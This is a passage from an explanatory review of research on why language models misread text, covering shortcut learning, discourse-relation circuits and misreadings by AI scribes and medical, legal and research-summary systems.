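| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 57 | 53 |
| People | 76 | not tested |

The human score of 76% comes from nine students of English, who judged 50 of the short stories. They found the task hard too, so a low score does not mean that a model failed at something simple. Nobody measured how well people do on the long stories, so it is unclear how badly the models did on them.

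Students and models can also get equal scores while making different mistakes. The students mostly missed contradictions, which Ahuja and colleagues attribute to limited memory. The models more often reported contradictions where there were none. They flagged a character's bluff and the magic in fairy tales as inconsistencies, and lost track of who was still alive. Some of the contradictions they reported may be real, because the test assumes that the original stories contain no plot holes.

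More reasoning helped very little, and o1's accuracy fell from 71% to 69% when its reasoning effort was raised from low to high. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often settled on a wrong suspicion and kept pursuing it. The number of sentence pairs that could contradict each other grows roughly with the square of a story's length, so a model cannot write out a check of every pair in a long story.

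The study then used its best system to look for contradictions in summaries written by language models. The system flagged 31% of the original fairy tales and 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate of any model. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he then chases a prince. A summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the waking, so a sleeping dragon chased the prince. The percentages are rough because the system was right only about three-quarters of the time on short stories, but the dragon example is a real error and easy to miss without the original.

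These models all date from 2024 and early 2025. The best score on SimpleBench's everyday reasoning questions has more than doubled since o1-preview, so the plot-hole scores probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

### Switching off a model's story features

Liu and colleagues studied what a model uses when it processes a story. They examined features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that a separate program has identified. Some features become more active the more a text resembles a story, with characters, a sequence of events and a world readers can imagine. They found 2,529 of these in Gemma 2 and 1,211 in Llama 3.1, less than 1% of all features in each model, and switched them off.

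The models then became bad at telling stories. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama without its character features wrote general advice on bicycle repair. Three of the researchers compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories. In each pair, one text was written without the model's story features and the other without the same number of random features. The researchers didn't know which was which, and in 78 pairs they judged the text written without story features to be less story-like.

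The effect on tests of understanding was smaller. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with switching off random features:

| Test | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze, English | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| CosmosQA, on causes and effects in personal blogs | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| OpenBookQA, on elementary science | +2.6 | −0.3 |

The loss is largest on continuing a story, and neither model got clearly worse at science, so the features contribute something specific to stories. But Llama started at 85% on Story Cloze, so a loss of this size leaves most of its ability intact. Its scores on the Russian, Chinese and Hindi versions barely changed, which suggests it relies on other features in those languages.

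Characters seem to matter most. Liu and colleagues grouped the features by whether they were most closely tied to characters, events or the story's world. In both models, switching off the character features damaged the sequence of events in new stories more than switching off the event features did. The two groups were almost the same size in Llama, so the number of missing features alone does not explain the difference there.

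Many of the features have less to do with meaning. According to their automatically generated descriptions, some respond to punctuation and the ends of sentences, which also differ between stories and other text. Part of the drop on Story Cloze could therefore come from losing information about a story's style rather than about how its events connect.

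## Why the errors persist

Researchers have offered several explanations for why language models misread text. The models may rely on shortcuts, such as using punctuation to help pick the right ending for a story. The errors may also come from the training text, the design of the models or the tests themselves. More than one explanation can be true, since different failures may have different causes, but the explanations lead to different predictions.

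### Shortcuts

The classic evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Mary was pushed by Kim" implies "Kim pushed Mary". A program could get this right just by checking that every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, but it would then wrongly accept "Mary pushed Kim" as well.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were doing this. The models had learned the task from MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. McCoy and his co-authors looked for three shortcuts and counted how many MNLI pairs supported or contradicted each one:

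| Accept the second sentence if ... | Example where this fails | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| all its words occur in the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| it is an unbroken string of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| it is a complete grammatical part of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

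They then generated HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which make the shortcut give the wrong answer. On that half, the four models they tested mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, one of the four, got 84% on ordinary MNLI pairs but 0% on HANS pairs whose second sentence swapped the two people, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

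HANS is harder than it looks. Crowd workers got only 76% right, though three linguists got 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was yes or no, so they were not using the shortcuts.

The training data probably caused most of the problem. About half of the 261 exceptions to the word-matching shortcut had a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about "not" and keep the shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI. But the fix did not always generalize. In one experiment, the added pairs included passive sentences only where the answer was no, and BERT apparently learned a new shortcut in place of the old one, since it then rejected every passive pair where the answer was yes.

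These are the scores of some later systems on the pairs where each shortcut fails (in %). The BERT figures come from *UNMASK* (2026) and the others from Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*:

| System | All words occur | Unbroken string | Grammatical part |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, usual training | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| BERT, best correction method | 55 | 19 | 35 |
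| Llama 2, 13 billion | 42 | 6 | 1 |
| The same, reasoning in writing | 75 | 57 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 74 | 80 |
| GPT-4, reasoning in writing | 100 | 61 | 94 |

GPT-4 also got about 96% right where the answer was yes, so it did not get these scores by rejecting everything. HANS may have been in its training data, since the test had been public for years. Its remaining errors are mostly on unbroken strings, and some of those sentences are garden paths. For example, "The judges heard the actors resigned" does not imply "The judges heard the actors". People struggle with such sentences too, and GPT-5 got most garden paths right at high reasoning effort. There seem to be no published HANS scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, but those models probably make few of BERT's mistakes.

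Yuan and colleagues also concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts. Their HANS results support this only for prompts that included worked examples. With three examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored below 4% in all three columns, while the 7-billion version scored between 33% and 75%. Without examples, the larger model did at least as well as the smaller one. The examples came from MNLI, where the shortcuts usually work, so the larger model may simply have learned the shortcuts from them more readily.

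Other shortcuts may have lasted longer. When Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant true statement such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence, GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 86% to 54%. The drop alone is weak evidence of a shortcut, because such an odd addition might also make a careful reader hesitate. But GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often, as we would expect if it associated "not" with that label. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), a review, describes a similar shortcut in question answering, where systems looked for words that the question and the passage share. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), models generally did worse on sentence pairs with fewer words in common, although those pairs also tended to be longer.

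New test sets still contain clues of this kind. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) examines inference tests in Hebrew. On one of them, a program that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 58% right, where guessing gives 33%. On another, HENTAILMENT, it got only 42%. Two small commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, matched 80% and 74% of the HENTAILMENT labels without being shown any examples, and clues in the second sentence can't explain scores that high. Two human annotators matched 83% and 89%.

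### What writers leave out

Writers seldom spell out what readers can work out. Few people would write "Kim pushed Mary, the push knocked her off balance, and she therefore fell." A model that learns by predicting text may get little direct training on these causal links. If this is a major cause of errors, models should do worse on discourse relations without a connective and on facts too obvious to mention.

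Models do worse on discourse relations that aren't marked by a connective, but poor training coverage may not be the only reason. Li and Carenini compare Thai and Nigerian Pidgin, for which the fine-tuned systems had about 8,000 labelled pairs each. All the models did much better on Thai, which Li and Carenini attribute to the Thai corpus having many connectives and the Pidgin corpus few. But the languages differ in other ways, and the models were probably trained on far more Thai than Pidgin. People also find it harder to agree on unmarked relations, so these would be harder for a model even if training had covered them well.

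Training also gives models indirect practice at inferring unstated relations. Many texts say that somebody fell because somebody else pushed them, and a model could apply this to sentences without a "because". RoBERTa seems to have done something similar when it got better at implicit relations after training on explicit ones with the connectives removed.

Models also make more errors on questions that leave out information. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer six rewordings of each of about 370,000 questions and sorted the questions by how often it was wrong. The odds of a question falling into a worse category were 2.4 times as high if it was vague and 1.8 times as high if it had complicated clauses. The odds were only 10% higher for questions with rare words, which often confuse people. Some of these errors may not be misreadings, because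 a vague question can have several good answers when the answer key allows only one. The study shows only that vagueness and errors go together, since it did not test whether making the questions more specific would fix the answers.

### Combining the meanings of words

Dentella and colleagues suggested that language models may have a more basic defect, the lack of a compositional operator. This mechanism would build the meaning of a sentence from its words and grammar. In "Kim pushed Mary", for example, it would identify Kim as the pusher from the position of her name. A model without it would have to rely on which words usually occur together. The model should then fail whenever those patterns don't show who did what, and more training on text should not help much.

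Newer models' results count strongly against this. OpenAI's o1 answered all 40 of Dentella and colleagues' questions correctly. GPT-5 made no mistakes on sentences like "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", in which either person could plausibly have done the climbing. McCoy and colleagues likewise chose their words so that any of the people could plausibly do any of the actions, and GPT-4 still got all the word-matching pairs right. A contributor to the linguistics blog Language Log asked GPT-5 for a parse tree of "They cancelled the ceremony to honor Tom Hanks". It drew two, one for each meaning, and judged that the ceremony, rather than the cancellation, was probably meant to honour him. This was a single informal test, and a model could learn to draw such trees from textbooks.

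The models must have some way of combining words with their order, even without working through a sentence in writing. GPT-4 got its 100% without written reasoning, and Llama 2's probabilities favoured the right answer to all 40 questions before it had written anything. This mechanism may be less reliable than the human one, or other processes may sometimes override it, as seems to happen with negation.

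Dentella and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller for the claim that statistical learning on text cannot produce the ability to understand meaning. The argument is that meaning connects words to things outside the text, but a model trained only on text is given only the words.

This argument is hard to test with reading tasks, because even after a perfect score, one could still say that the model handles the words correctly without knowing what they refer to. The argument also can't explain why a model reads one sentence correctly and misreads the next, since both consist only of words. Many current models also learn from pictures and human feedback, so the argument no longer applies to them in its simplest form.

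### Abilities that the task hides

A test can also require skills besides the one it is meant to measure, such as following instructions or remembering a list of labels. Li and Carenini cite a 2024 study by Hu and Frank, which found that such demands reduce the performance of small models more than that of large ones. If so, simpler tests should reveal abilities that harder ones hide, especially in small models.

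Li and Carenini's own results for the word "otherwise" fit this well (accuracy in %):

| The prompt contains | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion | Qwen3, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 24 | 32 | 34 |
| Labels and definitions | 21 | 45 | 49 |
| Labels, definitions and examples | 16 | 51 | 66 |

The extra information nearly doubled the largest model's score but lowered the smallest model's by a third. The smallest model had more help with the labels but also a longer prompt. Even the smaller GPT-Neo had reached 56% when scored by its probabilities.

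*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern. On one set of arguments whose conclusions don't follow, GPT-4o was right 30% of the time when simply asked, 85% when it reasoned step by step and 95% when it saw examples. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was right 3% of the time when simply asked and 2% when it saw examples. But the right answer was always no, so the examples may have raised GPT-4o's score merely by making it more inclined to say no.

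Prompt wording can matter even for strong models. Rakshit and colleagues found that some reasoning models came close to the textbook answers about which sentences are grammatical once they were prompted to answer as an expert in generative syntax, a branch of linguistics. The models could apparently apply the rules already, but the original prompt had not made clear that the question was about them.

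Hidden ability is a weaker explanation for GPT-5's results in DiscoTrack, because GPT-5 is not a small model and people did better on the same tasks.

### Model size and reasoning time

If models only needed more capacity or more time to think, larger models and longer reasoning should help on every task. They help very unevenly, as Li and Carenini's results show (in %, without examples unless stated):

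| Task | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion | Qwen3, 32 billion | GPT-5-mini, low effort | GPT-5-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with dates | 47 | 80 | 82 | 87 | 88 |
| "Otherwise", with examples | 16 | 51 | 66 | 52 | 72 |
| "Just" (90 sentences), with examples | 40 | 56 | 64 | 66 | 66 |
| Five-sentence stories put in order | 17 | 67 | 71 | 68 | 76 |
| Structure of board-game chats | 5 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 39 |
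| Order of events in the news | 26 | 40 | 41 | 39 | 43 |
| PDTB relations | 22 | 36 | 37 | 43 | 47 |

Scores on every task improved as model size increased from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Above 14 billion, the relation score stayed almost flat, while the score for "otherwise" kept rising.

Li and Carenini conclude that longer reasoning consistently improved date arithmetic but often just made models more verbose on many other tasks. GPT-5-mini's results don't fit this contrast very well. It gained only one point on date arithmetic, perhaps because its score was already near the top, but 20 points on "otherwise" and about 7 on stories and chats.

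Whether high effort helps may depend more on whether the prompt contains everything needed for the answer. On "otherwise", high effort raised GPT-5-mini's score by one point when the prompt gave only the labels, seven when it gave definitions, and 20 when it gave examples. More thinking apparently helped the model apply a distinction that the prompt had explained, but not work out what the annotators meant by a bare label. This would also explain the small gains on PDTB relations, where much of the missing information is the annotators' conventions. However, high effort did not help with "just", even when the prompt gave examples.

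### The circuits for discourse relations

Test scores can't show whether a model represents discourse relations at all. *Discursive Circuits* looked inside a medium-sized version of the old model GPT-2 for the parts that do this work. The method compares two runs of the model that differ only in the connective:

1. The model reads "Bob is hungry" and two possible endings, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed". After "so" it should choose the first, and after "but" the second.
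2. The researchers run the model with "so" and record the signal on every connection between its components.
3. They run it again with "but", replacing the signal on one connection with the recorded one. If the model now leans more towards "he goes to the canteen", that connection carries information about the relation.
4. They rank the connections by their average effect over 32 items with the same relation. Then they replace the signals on the highest-ranked ones together.

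Let L be the logit of the "so" ending minus the logit of the "but" ending. The effect of a connection in step 3 is

effect = L with the signal replaced − L without the replacement

Measuring this separately for every connection would take very long, so the researchers used an approximation that was about a thousand times faster. For step 4, they calculated

faithfulness = L in the "but" run after the replacements / L in the normal "so" run

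Suppose L is 7 when the model reads "so". If replacing 200 signals in the "but" run brings L to 6.3, those 200 connections have a faithfulness of 90%.

For most of the 13 PDTB relations, circuits of roughly 200 connections, or 0.2% of the total, reached about 90%. The same number of random connections had almost no effect. But a circuit for a quite different task, predicting "John" after "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to", reached about 50%, so a good part of the effect may come from general mechanisms for choosing the next word.

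The circuits for different discourse relations shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections. The connections used only for discourse relations, and not for simpler features such as synonyms or negation, were mostly in the middle and upper layers.

The PDTB circuits also worked on texts from other annotation frameworks. With about 200 connections, they did nearly as well on RST and SDRT data as circuits found using those data. SDRT was the hardest, with a faithfulness of only 50% at 100 connections, partly because its board-game chats contain exclamations like "yay!!!!!" and sentences without a subject, which are rare in newspapers.

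This transfer is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers first matched the RST and SDRT labels to PDTB relations and then used the same connectives for all the texts. The result shows that the same connections in GPT-2 handle "because" in a newspaper and in a chat, but not that the model has learned what the frameworks have in common.

Fine-tuning on the task may also have created the circuits instead of revealing ones that already existed. After training on the answer format alone, GPT-2 scored near chance, with 46% right on the original endings and 58% on the alternatives. It reached 80% only after fine-tuning on the task itself.

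The main experiments always included the connective, so they provide no evidence about implicit relations. A small extra test used 100 pairs without a connective, like "Girls like math" and "Boys like sports". Disrupting the comparison circuits changed the model's predictions fastest, which suggests that the model had treated the pairs as contrasts. This is early evidence that the same circuits also process implicit relations.

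### Matching explanations to failures

No single explanation covers all the failures:

| Failure | Best-supported explanation | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| BERT accepts "The doctor paid the actor" | A shortcut learned from the training pairs | How far the repair carries over to new kinds of sentence |
| Base models continue "not an amphibian" with "frog" | A shortcut that overrides a working negation process | Switching off the shortcut leaves about a third of the answers wrong |
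| Llama 2 gives wrong replies although its probabilities are right | The task hides the ability | Comparing two given answers is easier than writing one |
| GPT-5 misreads garden paths at low effort | Too little reasoning | Some of the answer keys are questionable |
| GPT-5-mini chooses the wrong PDTB labels | Unfamiliar conventions | Too little practice with unmarked relations would look much the same |
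| GPT-5.4 loses track of 100 movements in a story | None fits well | How long it could reason |

The row on PDTB labels is the hardest to settle. An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the text and the task independently. It would use sentence pairs whose relation people agree on, each shown with and without its connective. For each version, the model would give a label and separately answer a plain question such as "Would Mary have fallen if Kim had not pushed her?" The experiment would also include pairs with similar words but a different relation. In "Kim pushed Mary. She had fallen asleep", the second sentence gives the reason for the push, so a model that merely associates pushing with falling would get the relation backwards.

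| If the main cause is ... | the model should ... |
|---|---|
| unfamiliar labels | answer the questions well but choose the wrong labels, even with a connective |
| too little practice with unmarked relations | do well with a connective and badly without one, on both labels and questions |
| a shortcut based on typical word pairs | do well on the ordinary pairs and badly on the altered ones, on both labels and questions |

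People would have to answer the same items, because some pairs will be harder for everyone when the connective is missing. Running a current model at low and high reasoning effort would also show which of its errors disappear at high effort.

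## Errors of meaning in medical, legal and news use

A model that mistakes sequence for cause loses a point on a PDTB test. In a medical note, the same mistake could lead it to record that a drug caused a rash that merely followed it, and the next doctor might then avoid a drug the patient needs. That doctor would have trouble noticing the error, because the wrong sentence reads as smoothly as a right one and the original conversation is rarely available.

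Evaluations of AI in practice often count "hallucinations", which are statements that the source doesn't support. The term covers both invention, as when a program's medical note lists a blood test that nobody mentioned, and misreading, as when the note reports a fever that the patient denied having. Tests of reading are mainly relevant to misreading.

### Negation and cause in clinical notes

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then checks and signs. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, separated misreadings from inventions in such notes. They tried 18 set-ups on 25 consultations each, and fifty doctors checked the resulting 450 notes sentence by sentence against the transcripts. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) had no support:

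| Kind of error | What the note does | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | States something nobody said | 82 | 43% |
| Negation | Denies a clinically relevant fact | 56 | 29% |
| Contextual | Mixes unrelated topics | 33 | 17% |
| Causality | Gives a cause nobody stated | 20 | 10% |

More than half of the unsupported sentences were therefore misreadings. Negation errors occurred about once for every eight notes. They appeared mostly in the treatment plan and contradicted what the doctor and patient had said.

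Inferring an unstated cause earns a model credit on the PDTB, but in a clinical note it is a causality error unless the doctor made the same inference. One of the prompts included an instruction not to add causes that the doctor hadn't specified.

The doctors rated 84 of the 191 unsupported sentences as major, meaning they could change the diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out relevant content from 1,712 sentences of the transcripts, and 286 of these omissions were major. There were more than three times as many major omissions as major unsupported sentences, although, as Asgari and colleagues stress, an unsupported sentence is more likely to be major than an omission.

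The overall rates combine good set-ups with bad ones, so they don't describe any scribe that a doctor would use. In one set-up, the model broke the transcript into separate facts before writing the note from them. This set-up produced 54 unsupported sentences in 25 notes, compared with 9 in a set-up without this step. Separating the facts may have removed the links between them, though Asgari and colleagues didn't test this. Of their two best set-ups, one produced one major unsupported sentence and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and the other produced two major unsupported sentences and no major omissions in 25 notes. They picked these two by their results on the same consultations, so the results might be worse on new ones.

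The model was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Everyone on the team worked for Tortus AI, which had its own note-writing product. In one of the 18 set-ups, clinicians wrote the notes instead. Their notes had slightly more unsupported statements than the model's and fewer omissions.

### Time, speakers and changes of mind

*One note in three* (2026) audited three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes they produced, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. The first search found 13,678 possible errors. An importance filter cut these to 5,898, and 618 remained after two AI models tried to refute each one. The rate therefore depends heavily on how strict the check is.

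Some of these failures were inventions, such as a made-up patient identity, but two kinds were misreadings. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion study, two of the three products used the history patients gave by telephone to write up the consultations as if a physical examination had taken place. If a patient says on the phone that her ankle is swollen, such a note reports the swelling as the doctor's finding, and a later reader will think the doctor saw it. In the other misreading, two of the products recorded a treatment as delivered even though the clinician had explicitly retracted it. This happened in a single consultation, so nobody knows how common it is.

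*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, published in June 2026, reports a similar mistake in summaries of phone calls between doctors about transferring heart-attack patients. Several times, a doctor said that a drug had been considered or was ready, and the summary recorded it as given. This is like concluding from "Kim dreamed that she pushed Mary" that Kim pushed her. The mistake could lead the receiving hospital to withhold a drug because it wrongly believes the patient has already had it. Two of the 31 summaries also listed events in the wrong order.

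Some of the "hallucinations" in these summaries were sensible inferences. One patient had cirrhosis and an altered mental state, and the model named hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that liver disease can cause. Neither doctor had mentioned it on the call, so the raters counted it as unsupported.

Timing errors were much more frequent in *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which used a language model to turn mental health records into timelines. Reviewers found 608 timing errors in 52 notes, and 50 of the notes had at least one. That is an average of about 12 per note, but each timeline contains many events, so most events may still have been timed correctly. In 151 cases, the system dated a drug that the patient was already taking to the time of admission. These errors matter because a doctor needs to know whether a symptom appeared before or after a drug was started. The system made the same error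 with demographic facts in another 24 cases, which is unlikely to harm anyone.

AI scribes also confuse speakers. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (April 2026) reported that this happened when relatives, staff or interpreters were in the room. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (October 2026) reports that a draft in a cardiology clinic turned a patient's account of an earlier cancer into the doctor's instruction "Advice: continue chemotherapy". A review from June 2026, *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, explains that a system can transcribe every word correctly and still assign them to the wrong person. A doctor's question about a symptom can then appear in the note as something the patient reported.

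Many other scribe errors have nothing to do with meaning. The cardiology clinic's scribe misheard the drug name "nebivolol" as the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (February 2026), a scribe with a camera got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, mostly birth dates, drug names and drug strengths. Only one listed error clearly reversed the meaning, a prawn allergy recorded as "nil known". *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found error rates of 23–25% in summaries of reports on stroke operations. About three-quarters of the errors gave the wrong side or vessel, though one model reported a successful operation as unsuccessful.

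AI scribes often copy an interpreter's errors into the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (July 2026) tested two scribes on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors, 10 in the patient's words and 10 in the doctor's. One scribe repeated 11 of the errors and the other repeated 12. They repeated 8 and 10 of the errors in the patient's words, but only 3 and 2 of those in the doctor's, probably because they could use what the doctor had originally said. The scribes didn't misread anything here, but nothing in the finished notes would warn a reader about the errors.

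Ontario's audit of AI scribes is probably the most widely reported. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (May 2026) reports simple tests of 20 approved scribes. Nine invented patient information, 12 recorded information incorrectly, and 17 missed key details about mental health. The incorrectly recorded information includes wrong drug names as well as any misreadings. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) quotes consultant Will Falk's objection that the tests were several years old, so they are probably weak evidence about the scribes of late 2026.

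### Clinicians make errors too

Comparisons of AI notes with human notes have produced conflicting results. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that AI notes were consistently worse, especially in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. *For the record*, a September 2026 review, found mixed evidence but reports that AI notes score well for organisation and thoroughness and that reviewers often prefer them. Different scribes and kinds of consultation could explain the conflict. Neither result measures misreading specifically, since a thorough and well-organised note can still contain a reversed negation.

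The evidence is more favourable for summaries of existing records. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a study by Van Veen and colleagues in which AI summaries were as good as those of medical experts in 45% of cases and better in 36%, so the experts' summaries were better in about a fifth. In a 2025 pilot, *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians often reviewed patient charts faster with AI summaries, without losing accuracy. Those summaries linked key details to the original documents so the physicians could check them.

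Most errors may also be fairly harmless. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency visits and found that individual errors had, on average, a low potential for harm, though a few could still be dangerous. Evidence on harm is scarce. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, in which only one study analysed the risk to patients.

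Doctors are supposed to catch the remaining errors before they sign. Physicians quoted by JMIR in response to the Ontario audit said that scribes are accurate when a physician reviews their output. A doctor may well catch an error like "patient reports no fun", but a missing "not" is harder to spot, especially for a busy doctor who only roughly remembers the consultation.

### Negation in medical images

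Some medical software matches images with descriptions, for instance to find X-rays that show one condition without another. Much of it builds on CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder produces a list of numbers, v for the image and t for the text, and the program compares them:

similarity = (v · t) / (|v| × |t|)

The model picks the description with the highest similarity score for the X-ray. If "no" barely changes the numbers that represent the text, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" will get almost the same score on every X-ray.

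In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on everyday photos, each with four descriptions to choose from. CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description said what the photo contained, but 3% of the time when it said what the photo didn't contain. Guessing would give 25%. A model can score below chance by ignoring "not" and preferring descriptions that mention something in the photo. Given a photo of a dog, such a model will prefer "This image does not include a dog" to the correct description, "This image does not include a cat".

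They also tested two medical models on chest X-rays. The models first chose between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung), then between "shows Lung Opacity" and "does not show Lung Opacity". Performance fell by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH. The two tasks differ in more than the negation, though, since only the first requires telling two conditions apart.

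Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, compared descriptions of the same healthy finding with and without a negation. "No pneumonia is seen" became "Aerated alveoli are seen", meaning the lungs contain air. All seven medical models they tested did worse on the negated versions. For the general-purpose CLIP, the gap was 15.4 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on negated descriptions reduced it to 9.8, and a method that mainly adjusted the layers most involved in negation reduced it to 2.8.

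After this training, most of the remaining errors had little to do with negation. On a harder test with several similar descriptions of each X-ray, the trained model chose the right description 55.6% of the time overall and 59.8% of the time on the part without negation. Before training, the figures were 24.6% and 46.2%.

CLIP can only compare descriptions, whereas chatbots that accept images write their own answers. Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CXR-ContraBench*, asked such models which finding was present on a chest X-ray. The options included a finding that was visible, such as "Consolidation", its negation, "No consolidation", and a different finding. From their percentages, the 235 answers divide up as follows:

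| Model | Right | Chose the negation of a visible finding | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, 4 billion | 74 | 153 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 71 | 153 | 11 |
| MedGemma, 27 billion | 122 | 105 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 147 | 25 | 63 |

Nearly all of the three open models' errors were reversals, but most of GPT-4o's were not. Fang and colleagues then added a simple rule that changes "No consolidation" to "Consolidation" whenever the question asks what is present. This raised the open models' scores to between 95% and 97%. But the right answer is always the finding that appears twice among the options, so a program could score 100% on this test without looking at the X-ray. The result therefore doesn't show that the rule would make a model safe to use.

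In another part of the study, the question was which finding was absent. If the answer key had "edema", the answer "No edema" counted as a contradiction. Many people would write "No edema" to mean that edema is the absent finding, so these errors are weak evidence of misreading.

One medical model, LLaVA-Med, made no reversals when asked what was present, but this may not be a good sign. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-Med kept all its correct answers on a different test when the researchers replaced every X-ray with the same photo of a cat.

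All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *NegVQA* (2025), which tested 20 models on negated questions about ordinary pictures, found that performance first fell and then rose as models got larger, so the best current models might do much better on X-rays too.

### Lost qualifications in research summaries

Suppose a drug reduced pain in 60% of 200 elderly patients in a trial, and a summary of the trial reads "the drug reduces pain". The summary leaves out whom the finding applies to, although it contains no invented facts. A doctor who relies on the summary might prescribe the drug to a young patient for whom it doesn't work.

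Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped the quantity ("60% of patients"), moved from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. These are the numbers of generalised texts for 100 medical abstracts:

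| | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 89 | 93 |

Most of the models generalised more when asked for accuracy, although a careful user would expect them to generalise less. DeepSeek's count of generalisations nearly doubled.

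Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how often they generalised, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had twice as many generalised texts as the abstracts, and this difference only narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. Llama and Claude fit this pattern, but ChatGPT-4.5 generalised less than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

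The study also compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles did. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. This is one of the clearer cases of professionals doing better than models, although the newest models in the study date from early 2025.

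A generalised conclusion isn't always a misreading. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" is normal style in a summary, and Peters and Chin-Yee deliberately didn't check whether the broader claims were justified. But the most frequent change was dropping a quantity, which is harder to excuse.

One possible cause of the exaggeration is that the models judge unquantified claims to be more convincing than people do. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests this cause and found signs of it when comparing the judgements of laypeople, scientists and models. Some of the exaggeration may also come from the papers. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a model usually interpreted the main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion. A model that sees only the abstract could therefore summarise it correctly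 and still overstate the finding.

### Definitions and exceptions in legal texts

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes on Bao and colleagues' artificial rules, where the prompt contained everything they needed. In a real contract, the meaning of a clause can depend on a definition many pages away. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) describes a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names on an attached list. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A language model was wrong about whether this clause covers a similar name that isn't on the list when given only the clause, but right when also given the definition.

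The three models used as readers in the study included GPT-6 Astra, so the problem affects the current generation. The model hadn't been shown the definition, but a lawyer would know from the capital letter that "Trademarks" is probably a defined term and would look it up. The mistake is most likely to cause harm when software searches a long contract and gives the model only the passages that seem relevant.

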